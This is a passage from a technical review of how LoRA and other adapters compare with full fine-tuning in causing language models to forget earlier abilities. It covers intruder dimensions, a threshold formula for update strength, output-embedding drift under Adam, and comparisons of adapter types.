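*Collaborative Parameter Learning* compares methods at equal levels of learning. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks and trained it on the ones it got wrong. They then counted how many of those it now answered correctly, and how many of the questions it had originally answered correctly it now got wrong.

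One experiment compared full fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices after both had learned nearly the same number of questions. Over the four benchmarks, full fine-tuning learned 549 and LoRA learned 551. Of the 3,215 questions the model had originally answered correctly, full fine-tuning lost 703 and LoRA lost 705. LoRA did slightly better on MMLU and school science but worse on medical exam questions, where it lost 286 and full fine-tuning lost 264.

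This is a near-perfect tie, but the comparison used stochastic gradient descent, an optimiser that moves each weight in proportion to its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight). Most LoRA training uses Adam or a close relative, which rescales the gradients first. In a separate full fine-tuning experiment on MMLU, the model learned almost four times as many questions with Adam as with stochastic gradient descent and lost only 8% more. The paper does not repeat the LoRA comparison with Adam, so it shows the tie only for the optimiser with the worse trade-off between learning and forgetting.

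The probe is also narrow. The questions used to test forgetting came from the same benchmarks as the training questions and had the same format. This is a sensible test of whether new facts displace similar old ones, but it does not measure performance on general text or other skills, where LoRA had done better in earlier work.

### A reasoning model that got worse at programming

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make one such model, Qwen3-8B, better at programming. They trained it on 80,000 programming questions with answers from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B.

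Full fine-tuning for nine epochs lowered the model's score on OJBench, a set of competition programming problems, from 18.8% to 8.7%, and on the similar LiveCodeBench-Pro from 25.4% to 22.1%. A rank-8 LoRA adapter scored even lower on both.

Programming was the target task, so this is not a retention result in the usual sense, but the base model could already program and lost part of that ability under both methods. Full fine-tuning also lowered scores outside programming, by 4.4 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 2 to 3 points on two of three maths benchmarks. LoRA was compared only on the two programming benchmarks, so we cannot tell whether it protected other abilities better.

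The researchers suggested that adapting to text in an unfamiliar style takes large weight changes, which a low-rank update may not be able to supply. The LoRA runs may also have been trained too little. The researchers reported a single learning rate, 0.00005, which is common for full fine-tuning and often low for LoRA. In another of their full fine-tuning experiments, the model's programming first got worse and took until the third epoch to recover. An adapter that learned more slowly might still not have recovered after nine epochs. Nobody has tested this explanation, which could be done by training LoRA at a range of learning rates.

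### Small losses with no full fine-tuning to compare

Some recent studies report that LoRA does little harm but did not run full fine-tuning for comparison. Chargeishvili's adapter for the FORM algebra language, for example, raised Qwen3-8B from 0% to 97.7% on 664 fully specified FORM tasks, while MMLU fell by 2.6 points. This does not show that LoRA prevented forgetting, because full fine-tuning on the same 4,633 examples might have lowered MMLU just as little.

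In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (November 2026), Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita looked for training settings that caused no loss of the base model's capabilities. They trained rank-32 LoRA on Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event, using 200,000 headlines labelled by a larger model. They measured retention with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and IFEval.

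When trained on the labels alone, the model improved at the headline task, and its general scores stayed near those of the base model. Most of the improvement was in how well the model's probabilities matched the right answers. Of the many combinations of settings tried, each with three seeds, five beat the base model on every test. Four of the five used a learning rate of 0.00005, and four used a small scaling constant, α = 8.

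This is good evidence that some LoRA settings avoid forgetting, but poor evidence about what LoRA usually does, because the researchers kept a combination only if it beat the base model on both the retention tests and the headlines. The five that remained therefore had to show no forgetting, whatever happened in the other runs.

Which combinations are kept also depends partly on chance. GPQA has only 198 questions, and three identical evaluations of the unchanged base model gave scores of 48.0%, 56.6% and 53.5%, so a setting could beat the base model on that test without being any better.

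In another experiment, the training text included the larger model's written reasoning with each label, so the adapter learned to reproduce both. The model then did worse on the main task than the label-only version. MMLU-Pro scores sometimes rose slightly, and the other retention scores stayed within normal variation. Dividing the same total rank between one adapter for the reasoning and one for the labels did not improve the results further.

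### When adapters learn as much as full fine-tuning

The evidence on specialisation is more consistent than the evidence on retention. Adapters perform about as well as full fine-tuning when the training data contain a modest amount of new material, but do worse as that amount grows.

In He and colleagues' comparison, bottleneck adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on seven of eight classification tasks and trailed it by 0.1 points on the other. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on most of Shuttleworth and colleagues' tasks. In the Llama-2 study, LoRA also matched full fine-tuning in chat quality on a broad mixture of instructions and conversations, even at low ranks.

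Continued pre-training on billions of tokens gives the opposite result, and the Brazilian study shows the change within one project. On its open clinical questions, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 1.1 points with 18 million tokens of training text and by 9.2 points with 70 million.

LoRA's limited rank plausibly explains why it can fall short of full fine-tuning. In the Llama-2 study, the change that full fine-tuning made to each weight matrix had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than the usual LoRA rank, and that rank grew as training continued. A low-rank update cannot reproduce such a change exactly, although rank 256 came close enough on the instruction data. Ashkboos and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that LoRA can match full fine-tuning given enough capacity, broad coverage of the model's layers and careful tuning.

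LoRA may be particularly well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a program rewards the good ones. The Brazilian team used full fine-tuning to teach the guidelines but rank-32 LoRA for a later reinforcement learning stage. They cited *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, as evidence that small adapters work for this kind of training. Accuracy on the true-or-false test rose from 71.1% to 83.9% in that stage. They did not run it with full fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether LoRA performed as well.

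### Why the studies disagree

**Unequal fit** explains part of the early evidence. In the Llama-2 study, low-rank LoRA models learned much less than the fully fine-tuned ones, which must account for some of their better retention. Unequal fit cannot explain the 2026 results. In the Brazilian study, LoRA learned slightly less than full fine-tuning, which should have helped its retention, and the knowledge study matched the number of questions learned.

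**Learning rate and scaling.** These are the best-supported causes. Part of the difficulty is that the same learning rate means different things in the two methods. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W, and let η be the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the first step of full fine-tuning changes W by

−η G

LoRA starts with B at zero, and by Shuttleworth and colleagues' derivation its first step changes the adapted matrix by

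−η (α/r)² G AᵀA

The gradient is the same, but LoRA's step also depends on the square of the scaling constant and on the random starting matrix A, which confines the change to r input directions. Using the same learning rate η for both methods therefore does not give them the same amount of training. Adam changes how the step depends on the scaling constant but does not remove the dependence.

Ashkboos and colleagues summarise the strength of a LoRA run as αη/r. Their five surviving settings had values of 0.0000125 or 0.000025. The FORM adapter, on the same base model, had a value of 0.0004, 16 to 32 times higher, and lost 2.6 points on MMLU. The tasks and optimisation schedules also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it agrees with Shuttleworth and colleagues' sweep and with Li and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, where a high learning rate caused about twelve times as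 much forgetting at the same GSM8K score.

The Brazilian result could have the same cause. It is the strongest evidence against LoRA but also the least explained, and will remain so until someone repeats the comparison with documented LoRA settings and a separate hyperparameter search for each method.

Data that differ more from the base model's pre-training text might force larger changes and so cause more forgetting. The Llama-2 study supports this: mathematical web pages, which were mostly English sentences, caused the least forgetting, and code caused more. Huang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in their study of reasoning models by changing the style of the answers while keeping the same pool of questions. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the substance of each solution, and Qwen3-8B wrote the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see". Full fine-tuning on these mixed answers raised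 the OJBench score from 18.8% to 25.4%, whereas answers written entirely by GPT-OSS-120B cut it to 8.7%. Scores on the science and maths tests also held up better with the mixed answers.

The unfamiliarity of the new material does not fully explain the losses, though. The base Qwen3-8B knew so little FORM that it could not write one valid program in the main tests, yet the FORM adapter lowered its MMLU score only slightly. The amount of training does not explain the difference either. Judging by the published batch sizes, the FORM adapter took about 720 optimisation steps, while the Brazilian LoRA run on the smaller set lost more after about 420.

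Abilities that developers add after pre-training, by training a model to follow instructions or to reason, may be easier to damage than those from pre-training. The early LoRA results came from RoBERTa and from Llama-2-7B without instruction tuning. The Brazilian team and Huang and colleagues started from models with extensive later training, and both saw large losses. Huang and colleagues found that the same kind of training data that harmed Qwen3-8B improved its base version, which lacked that later training. It also improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a different reasoning model, and they suggested that Qwen3-8B suffered because its developers had trained it more thoroughly. These tests all used full fine-tuning, so they show that the starting model affects how much is lost, but not whether it changes the ranking of LoRA and full fine-tuning.

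The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Those that favour LoRA measured loss on pre-training text or accuracy on commonsense questions, while the others measured instruction following, questions close to the training material, or the target skill itself. LoRA might protect general language ability but do more harm to abilities closer to the target task. However, on Brazilian university entrance exams, which test general knowledge, LoRA lost 3.9 points with the smaller training set, while full fine-tuning lost 1.5.

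A single experiment could separate these causes by starting from one instruction-tuned model, tuning the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning, matching the two on the target task, and running every kind of probe on the same pair of models. None of the studies above did all of this. LoRA protected a model's other abilities better than full fine-tuning in most of the early tests but not in several recent ones, so choosing it for that reason does not replace testing the adapted model.

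## How an adapter disturbs abilities held in frozen weights

An adapter can damage a model's other abilities without changing any stored weight, because it alters the activations that the frozen layers receive. In LoRA models, researchers have traced a sizeable part of the forgetting to strong new directions in the adapted weight matrices. Also training the model's output layer on data that lack much of the old vocabulary causes a separate and sometimes far larger loss. Nearly all of this evidence comes from LoRA, and only some of the reasoning extends to bottleneck adapters.

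### Intruder dimensions

If training only adjusts what a weight matrix already does, each strong direction in the adapted matrix's singular value decomposition should closely resemble one in the base matrix's. Shuttleworth and colleagues checked this with the cosine between directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They call a singular vector y of the adapted matrix an intruder dimension if

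maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where x₁, x₂ and so on are all the singular vectors of the base matrix and ε is a cut-off such as 0.5. Their counting procedure is short:

1. Decompose the weight matrix before and after training.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of the adapted matrix, usually ten.
3. Compute the cosine between each of them and every output direction of the base matrix, ignoring the sign.
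4. Count a direction as an intruder if its largest cosine is below ε.
5. Add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

In high dimensions, a matrix can acquire a new direction that resembles none of the base matrix's directions, even though those together span the whole space. An equal mix of n perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/√n with each of them, which for n = 4,096 is 1/64, or about 0.016.

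Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in Llama-2-7B models adapted with LoRA at ranks up to 256, and in RoBERTa models at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten strongest directions, even with much looser cut-offs of 0.6 to 0.9. Four variants of LoRA also produced intruders.

### A small case worked through

Take a 100 by 100 matrix with one strong direction of strength 5 and 99 weak directions with strengths evenly spaced between 0.99 and 1.01. Call the weak output directions u₂ to u₁₀₀ and the weak input directions v₂ to v₁₀₀, and mix each set evenly:

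a = (u₂ + … + u₁₀₀)/√99

b = (v₂ + … + v₁₀₀)/√99

The adapter then adds the rank-one update 3abᵀ. The original matrix multiplied an input along b by about 1 and sent it out along a. The adapted matrix multiplies it by about 1 + 3 = 4, so a becomes its second-strongest direction, after the old direction of strength 5. The cosine of a with each old weak direction is 1/√99, or about 0.10, and its cosine with the old strong one is 0. Both are below the cut-off of 0.5, so a counts as an intruder. It is the only one, because each remaining weak direction of the adapted matrix has a cosine above 0.6 with some old direction.

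An update can be as large as 3abᵀ, which has a Frobenius norm of 3, without creating any intruders. An update that adds δ to the strength of each of the 99 old weak directions has a Frobenius norm of δ√99, which equals 3 when δ = 3/√99, or about 0.30. The weak strengths rise from about 1 to about 1.3, but every direction stays the same, so the intruder count is zero.

For an input along one old weak direction, such as v₂, both updates add a vector of length 0.30 to an output of length about 1. The spread-out update adds it along u₂, so the output only gets longer. The rank-one update adds it along a, whichever weak direction the input lies along. This raises the cosine between the outputs for v₂ and v₃ from 0 to about 0.13. Unrelated inputs now produce slightly similar outputs, which affect every later layer.

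### Why LoRA creates them and full fine-tuning rarely does

LoRA can change each matrix along at most r directions, so a large change must be strong in some of them. The target task's training data determine these directions, and nothing in training steers them towards the base model's own. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to each of the base model's directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues note that one would expect adding such a direction, with a strength above the matrix's largest singular value, to create an intruder dimension.

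LoRA concentrates the change further because its update is the product of two trained matrices, and multiplying them exaggerates differences in strength. If A and B each have strengths 2 and 1 along matching directions, BA has strengths 4 and 1. To test whether this matters, Shuttleworth and colleagues gave A equal strengths in all its directions, froze it and trained only B. The number of strong intruders fell sharply.

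An intruder starts with a small singular value, which grows during training until it is among the largest in the matrix. With rank-8 LoRA on a sentence-entailment task, more training data produced more intruders, until their number levelled off. The random seed made almost no difference, so intruders are a regular result of LoRA training rather than an accident of the starting values.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight separately, and in language models it mostly makes small changes to existing directions, though there are exceptions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the ten strongest directions in a Llama-2 model trained on code, they found similar numbers of intruders with full fine-tuning and LoRA, which they attributed to the large shift from ordinary language to code. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) counted intruders in an image classifier, ViT-Base, and found that full fine-tuning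 produced some of the highest counts of any method on both image datasets. The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning is therefore best established for language models.

### Scaling the intruders down

Models with more intruders tended to forget more. Across a sweep of learning rates and training lengths for RoBERTa, Shuttleworth and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.97 between the number of intruders and the loss on pre-training text. In the Llama-2 models, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly correlated with accuracy on the target task in either set of models.

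A correlation could simply mean that longer or harsher training causes both intruders and forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly after training. In each matrix that had one, they took the strongest intruder, with strength σ and directions u and v, and computed

W_new = W + (α/r) B A + (λ − 1) σ u vᵀ

With λ = 1 nothing changes, and with λ = 0 the intruder disappears. They then measured accuracy on the target task and loss on pre-training text again:

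| Model and target task | LoRA rank | λ | Change in target accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, sentence entailment | 1 | 0.5 | −2.7% | −13.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 16 | 0.5 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | 0.5 | −3.3% | −8.3% |

All changes are relative to the unmodified LoRA model. In two of these cases, scaling down one direction per matrix removed a third of the forgetting and barely reduced performance on the target task. The trade-off is less favorable in the other rows, especially at low rank, where a single direction accounts for more of what the adapter has learned.

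As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down an original direction of similar strength in the RoBERTa matrices. Forgetting rose sharply, and target accuracy fell more than it had when they scaled down the intruder. Making the intruder 50% stronger also increased forgetting, while target accuracy stayed roughly flat. These tests are good evidence that intruders cause forgetting and that the target task doesn't need them at full strength.

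These results are weaker evidence that intruders cause most of the damage. Even with λ at 0.1, the largest reduction in any of the RoBERTa models was 52%, and in some it was about 10 to 15%. Other intruders may cause part of the remaining damage, since the test changed only the strongest one in each matrix. Removing a singular direction also shifts the others slightly, so the procedure can't restore the base model exactly. But some of the damage may be unrelated to intruders.

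The number of intruders is also a crude measure. *VeFA* (2025) found intruders in a larger RoBERTa model too, on six language-understanding tasks, and reported that the layers with the most intruders were not always those where the intruding part of the update was largest. *Beyond LoRA* found that intruder counts often did not match the gap between training loss and test loss on the target task. This is weak evidence about forgetting, because the comparison used only the target task's data, but it is a reason not to treat a low count as a sign of general quality. To anticipate damage, a developer needs to know how strong an update can get before it causes harm.

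### The critical strength of an update

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for the point at which an intruder appears. They multiply a trained LoRA update by a number s, so that the adapted matrix is W + sγBA, where γ is the scaling constant α/r. At s = 1 the adapter acts as trained, and at s = 2 its update is twice as strong. The predicted critical value is

s* = θ / (γ σ₁(BA))

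The denominator σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, which is the strength of the update's strongest direction. The numerator θ is the strength a new direction needs to stand out from the base matrix, and it depends only on that matrix's singular values. If θ is 3 and σ₁(BA) is 2, then s* is 1.5, so the adapter could grow to 1.5 times its current strength before it created an intruder. A value below 1 means that the adapter has already crossed the threshold.

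For a square matrix with p singular values, the formula for θ simplifies to

1/θ = (1/p) Σ z / (z² − σᵢ²)

where z is a number slightly above the largest singular value. Singular values close to the top contribute large terms and lower θ, so a matrix is easier to disturb when many of its values crowd together near the top. The choice of z is a weak point, because the term for the largest singular value grows without limit as z approaches it. Xie and Alanwar moved z from 0.01% to 3% above the largest value. In a typical matrix of the five ordinary text-generating models they checked, θ changed by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.4, which is tolerable for a prediction of this kind.

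The formula also assumes that the update's directions have no special relation to the base matrix's. Xie and Alanwar tested how much this matters with artificial updates of equal Frobenius norm, 2θ, in about 24 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B. Under the formula, a rank-one update in a random direction should create an intruder at s = 0.5, and it did in every matrix, at a median of 0.500. Updates along the matrix's strongest existing directions never created one. When the same norm was spread over 16 random directions, intruders appeared at about three times that strength. These results match the small case above, where an update that was both concentrated and in a new direction produced the intruder.

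In the main test, Xie and Alanwar took 18 real LoRA adapters on seven base models, increased s step by step for each of 9,840 adapted matrices, and recorded where the first intruder appeared. The prediction fell within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of the matrices, above the 70% pass mark they had set before running the scans. But guessing each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices does just as well, at 83%, because the thresholds within an adapter are similar.

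Unlike that guess, the formula needs no scan and can rank the matrices within an adapter by vulnerability, with a rank correlation of 0.66 against the measurements. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it identifies the one with the intruder about 89% of the time. It was equally accurate on six adapters that other people had trained. However, real adapters usually created intruders at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the formula predicted. Xie and Alanwar could explain most of the gap by measuring how each update lined up with the base matrix and by counting all of the update's strong directions instead of one.

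### What happens beyond the threshold

Crossing the threshold matters because general ability collapses not far beyond it. Xie and Alanwar put the scaled adapters back into the full models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text:

| LoRA adapter | Median measured threshold | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
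| Llama-3.1-8B, maths, rank 256 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |

A perplexity of 15,562 means the model can no longer predict English. Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times the base model's value correlated closely with the median threshold (rank correlation 0.86). That strength was 0.8 to 2.3 times the threshold.

Some adapters are already past the threshold when training ends. The same training recipe, LoRA at rank 256 on maths problems, left intruders in 91% of Mistral-7B's adapted matrices and in none of OLMo-2-7B's. The Mistral adapter roughly doubled perplexity, from 4.9 to 9.7, and lowered the score on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday scenes, from 62.6% to 53.4%. Base models differ widely in how strong an update they tolerate, which is another reason comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning disagree. A lower learning rate or scaling constant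 can bring an adapter under the threshold.

Stronger updates could do more damage just because they are larger. To separate the effect of size from that of position relative to the threshold, Xie and Alanwar scaled up only the layers that the formula placed above the threshold, then only those below it, with the same total Frobenius norm in both cases. In Mistral, perplexity reached 9,340 when they scaled up the layers above the threshold and 39 when they scaled up those below. In Qwen and Llama, the damage differed by a factor of only about 1.5. Xie and Alanwar regard these ratios as lower bounds, because matching the norm pushed some layers in the second group past their own thresholds.

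Staying below the threshold does not prevent forgetting either. The rank-256 maths adapter on Qwen2.5-7B had intruders in only a small share of its matrices, yet it raised perplexity by 0.35. Most of the mild forgetting in well-behaved adapters may happen below the threshold, where the formula is of little use for predicting its size.

The same threshold explains why full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders. A change with Frobenius norm F has a strength of F/4 in each direction if it is spread evenly over 16 directions, but only about F/20 if it is spread evenly over 385. When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the adapters' training data, the updates spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions. The strongest part of the change outside the base matrix's leading directions had a median strength of 0.005θ in Qwen and 0.008θ in Llama, and all 420 matrices stayed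 below the threshold. Many comparisons have still found that full fine-tuning can cause more forgetting than LoRA, so it must do so in some other way.

### Output embeddings of rare tokens

One such way runs through the last step of a language model, the output layer or output head. This layer holds a row of weights wₜ, called an output embedding, for every token t in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the final activation h by each row to get a score, zₜ = h · wₜ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

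pₜ = exp(zₜ) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

The gradient of the loss, −ln(p) for the correct token, with respect to one row is

- (pₜ − 1) h, if t is the correct token
- pₜ h, for every other token

Training moves weights against the gradient, so each step pulls the correct token's row of the output matrix towards the hidden state h and pushes all the other rows away from it. Tokens that are common in the new data get both pulls and pushes, while tokens that never appear as the right answer get only pushes. Training an English model on Korean text therefore slightly lowers, at every position, the scores of thousands of tokens that English needs.

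Each push is tiny, because the model already gives such tokens a very low probability. Han and colleagues argue that the optimiser Adam makes it large. Adam changes each weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero (it has nothing to do with the cut-off for intruders). If the gradient keeps the same sign and size g, then m is about g and √v is about |g|, and the two nearly cancel. With g = 0.000001 and the usual ε of 0.00000001, the step is 99% of the full learning rate. A gradient a million times larger would produce almost the same step. Gradients that switch sign average out in m and produce small steps, so what counts is how consistent the pushes are. Pushes on absent tokens are very consistent.

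This does not happen to the input embeddings, because a token's input embedding gets a gradient only when the token occurs in the text. Han and colleagues found that, in models with separate input and output tables, 35 to 51% of the input embedding weights had received no gradient by the end of training, while every output weight had received some.

They tested the mechanism by holding one group of weights fixed at a time during full fine-tuning on Korean. Fixing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31 to 51% of the forgetting in five small models, with no loss of learning. Fixing an equal number of weights in the attention and feed-forward layers removed 0.4 to 12%. Forgetting also depended on how much old vocabulary the new data lacked. For Pythia-410M, 34% of positions in the old text had a correct token that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the maths data, compared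 with 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.66 nats. This share correctly ranked the three datasets by forgetting for each of three models, but it predicted differences in forgetting between base models much less well.

Output embeddings contribute far less to forgetting when the new data share the old vocabulary. In two Pythia models trained on English instructions, freezing these embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% and 40%.

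### LoRA with a trained output head

LoRA normally leaves the output head frozen, which removes this source of damage. Han and colleagues showed how much depends on that default. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 40 million tokens of Korean, first with the head frozen and then with the head trained as well:

| Set-up | Qwen2.5-0.5B: forgetting | Qwen2.5-0.5B: learning | TinyLlama-1.1B: forgetting | TinyLlama-1.1B: learning |
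|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head frozen | 0.121 | 0.233 | 0.062 | 0.321 |
| Head trained | 2.820 | 0.194 | 1.018 | 0.319 |
| Head trained, larger ε for the head | 0.252 | 0.266 | 0.077 | 0.336 |

The values are in nats, averaged over three runs. In Qwen, forgetting rose 23-fold, from 0.121 to 2.820 nats. The lower value corresponds to an increase of about 13% in perplexity on the old text, and the higher value to an increase to about 17 times the original perplexity. The model also learned slightly less Korean. Raising Adam's ε for the head to 0.0001 removed about 91% of the damage. This change shrinks the steps of weights with tiny gradients and leaves the others mostly alone, so the result strongly supports the mechanism that Han and colleagues propose.

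The experiment's set-up limits the conclusion. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses one table for both input and output embeddings, so training the head also separated the two. TinyLlama already has separate tables and still showed a 16-fold rise, so the separation can't be the main cause. The learning rate was ten times the one for full fine-tuning, which suits LoRA but is high for a head with no rank limit. The experiment also covered only one rank and two small models.

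The frozen head explains only part of why LoRA retains more. Han and colleagues also trained TinyLlama at LoRA's high learning rate with no adapter and only the head frozen. Forgetting reached 5.13 nats, and the model became worse at Korean than before training. At that rate, LoRA's limit on rank was protecting the rest of the model. At the lower rate used for full fine-tuning, freezing the head nearly halved forgetting, from 0.355 to 0.188 nats.

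Drift in the output embeddings is also harder to repair afterwards than intruders are. In full fine-tuning, Han and colleagues found that the rows for absent tokens move largely in one shared direction. Subtracting this shared movement after training recovered less than 5% of the forgetting and harmed the new domain. Removing the rows' remaining, individual movements instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse, so those movements had been compensating for the shared drift. A developer who has to train the head therefore needs to control the drift during training.

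### What carries over to bottleneck adapters

The work on intruders and critical strength examined only full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoRA's variants. A bottleneck adapter, h + U f(D h), does not reduce to a single matrix, so the counting procedure does not apply to it directly.

The algebra still shows a close relationship. Suppose the adapter acts on the output of a weight matrix W, so that h = Wx, and suppose f is ReLU. For a given input, some of the m bottleneck numbers stay positive and ReLU sets the rest to zero. Let S be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive one and a 0 for the others. Leaving out bias terms, the output is

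h′ = (W + U S D W) x

For that input, the adapter behaves exactly like an update of rank at most m to W, so it can concentrate its change in a few strong new directions, as LoRA does. But S depends on the input, and with m = 64 it can take up to 2⁶⁴ values, so there is no single count of intruders for the model. A researcher could instead look for them in the matrix for each of many sample inputs, or in the average of those matrices.

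Approximating an adapter as linear would reduce it to a single matrix. *AdapterTune* (2026), a study of low-rank residual adapters on frozen image models, bases its theoretical analysis on such an approximation. If the activation function f is smooth, the approximation is accurate when the bottleneck values are small, but serious damage to the model's abilities is most likely when they are large.

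The critical-strength formula is less likely to transfer unchanged. It assumes that the update's directions are unrelated to those of W, but in the expression above the update contains W itself, because the adapter takes as input the activations that W produces. The update's input side is therefore biased towards the directions that W amplifies most. An update could still have a tolerable strength, and this is easy to test without a merged matrix by multiplying the adapter's correction by s, raising s step by step, and measuring perplexity on general text.

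The residual path does not prevent these disturbances. The next layer receives only the sum of the original h and the adapter's correction and cannot separate the two, so a large correction can swamp or distort the information in h. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes the residual path as ensuring that the pre-trained features are preserved, but this is true only in the sense that h is one term of the sum.

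The output-embedding mechanism should apply unchanged to bottleneck adapters, since it depends on softmax and Adam, not on how the adapter works. If the developer trains the head, the rows for tokens absent from the training data get the same one-sided updates. If the head is frozen, those rows do not change, but any adapter can still lower the tokens' scores by changing h. Han and colleagues tested only LoRA, so it is unknown how large the effect is with bottleneck adapters.

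Measuring activations doesn't require the missing matrix. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang and colleagues ran the same general-knowledge and reasoning examples through each model before and after adaptation and compared how the examples' activations were arranged relative to one another. They linked forgetting to distortion of this arrangement, not simply to how far the activations had moved. The small case shows the same pattern. The spread-out update made every weak output longer but kept the outputs at right angles, while the rank-one update drew them together. Huang and colleagues tested LoRA variants, orthogonal fine-tuning and a method that rescales activations, but no bottleneck adapter. In 2021, He and colleagues took a similar measurement with bottleneck adapters in BERT, using the target tasks' own text. Repeating it on general text, alongside a direct test of forgetting, would show whether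 bottleneck adapters damage a model in the same way as LoRA.

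## Choosing the adapter's type, size, place and strength

A developer can limit much of this damage through a few settings. Current evidence supports plain LoRA as the default, with a modest rank and a learning rate tuned for each base model. The strength of the update seems to matter more than the type of adapter.

### The type of adapter

Two comparisons from 2026 cover the main alternatives to plain LoRA but disagree about which retains most. They have five methods in common, and one of them adds HRA:

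- **LoRA** adds the low-rank update BA to the weight matrix W.
- **DoRA** adds a similar update but trains the length of each row of the result separately from its direction.
- **PiSSA** takes the strongest singular components of W as the starting values of B and A, then trains them.
- **MiLoRA** does the same with the weakest components.
- **Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT)** multiplies W by a matrix that rotates blocks of its input. The block size sets the number of parameters.
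- **HRA** multiplies W by a chain of reflections.

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with several methods on 50,000 worked maths solutions. Their general score averages results on a set of factual questions, a set of reasoning tasks and IFEval. The first two columns of figures below show their results for adapters of about 20 million parameters. Li and colleagues compared the six methods in 12 settings, eight with language models and four with an image generator. They tuned the learning rate for each method and ran three seeds. The last column shows each method's average rank for forgetting, where 1 means it forgot the least.

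| Method | Change in maths score | Change in general score | Average forgetting rank, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +7.2 | −7.8 | 1.58 |
| DoRA | +7.0 | −6.7 | 2.75 |
| PiSSA | +9.2 | −22.2 | 5.25 |
| MiLoRA | +7.3 | −9.4 | 3.42 |
| OFT | +11.6 | −2.6 | 4.58 |
| HRA | not tested | not tested | 3.42 |

OFT learned the most and forgot the least in the single-run study, but ranked fifth of six on forgetting in the tuned study, where LoRA forgot the least in nine of the 12 settings.

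Chance variation between single runs does not explain OFT's lead over LoRA. Huang and colleagues trained both at four matched sizes, on two base models and two subjects, and OFT had the higher general score in 14 of the 16 pairs. Its lead mostly disappeared at the largest size, where it ranged from −1.2 to +3.6 points.

The shared learning rate does not explain it by itself either. Huang and colleagues trained every adapter at 0.0002. Li and colleagues tuned the rates, and in four of their eight language-model settings LoRA and OFT ended up with the same one, either 0.0001 or 0.0003. LoRA forgot less in all four, though one difference was within the variation between seeds. For maths on Llama-3.1-8B at the middle size, loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.037 nats with LoRA and 0.074 with OFT. In the other four settings, the method with the lower rate forgot less, so the learning rate does affect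 forgetting.

A shared learning rate may still have hurt LoRA's results. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, LoRA lowered the maths score by 2 to 4 points at every rank, while full fine-tuning raised it by about 6. An adapter that worsens performance on its own target task is probably badly tuned.

How retention was measured probably explains more. Huang and colleagues ran six further benchmarks on the Llama models. After maths training, the smallest OFT adapter averaged 56.8% across these and a LoRA adapter of the same size 50.0%. Almost nine-tenths of that gap came from two tests, ARC-Challenge (65.8% against 41.0%) and WinoGrande (22.9% against 11.6%). Both WinoGrande scores are far below chance, which again suggests cut-off or unreadable answers. OFT may therefore have better preserved the model's way of answering, a difference that loss on Wikipedia text would not show.

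The ranking of LoRA and OFT also depended on the measure within Li and colleagues' own study, which taught an image generator to draw 28 particular objects. LoRA changed the images generated from unrelated prompts less than OFT did at all four sizes, but OFT had the lower prediction loss on ordinary captioned photographs at three of them. The two language studies also differed in their training, with one running four epochs on solutions of up to 8,192 tokens and the other running one epoch on much shorter solutions. Applying both measures to the same adapters would show how much of the conflict remains.

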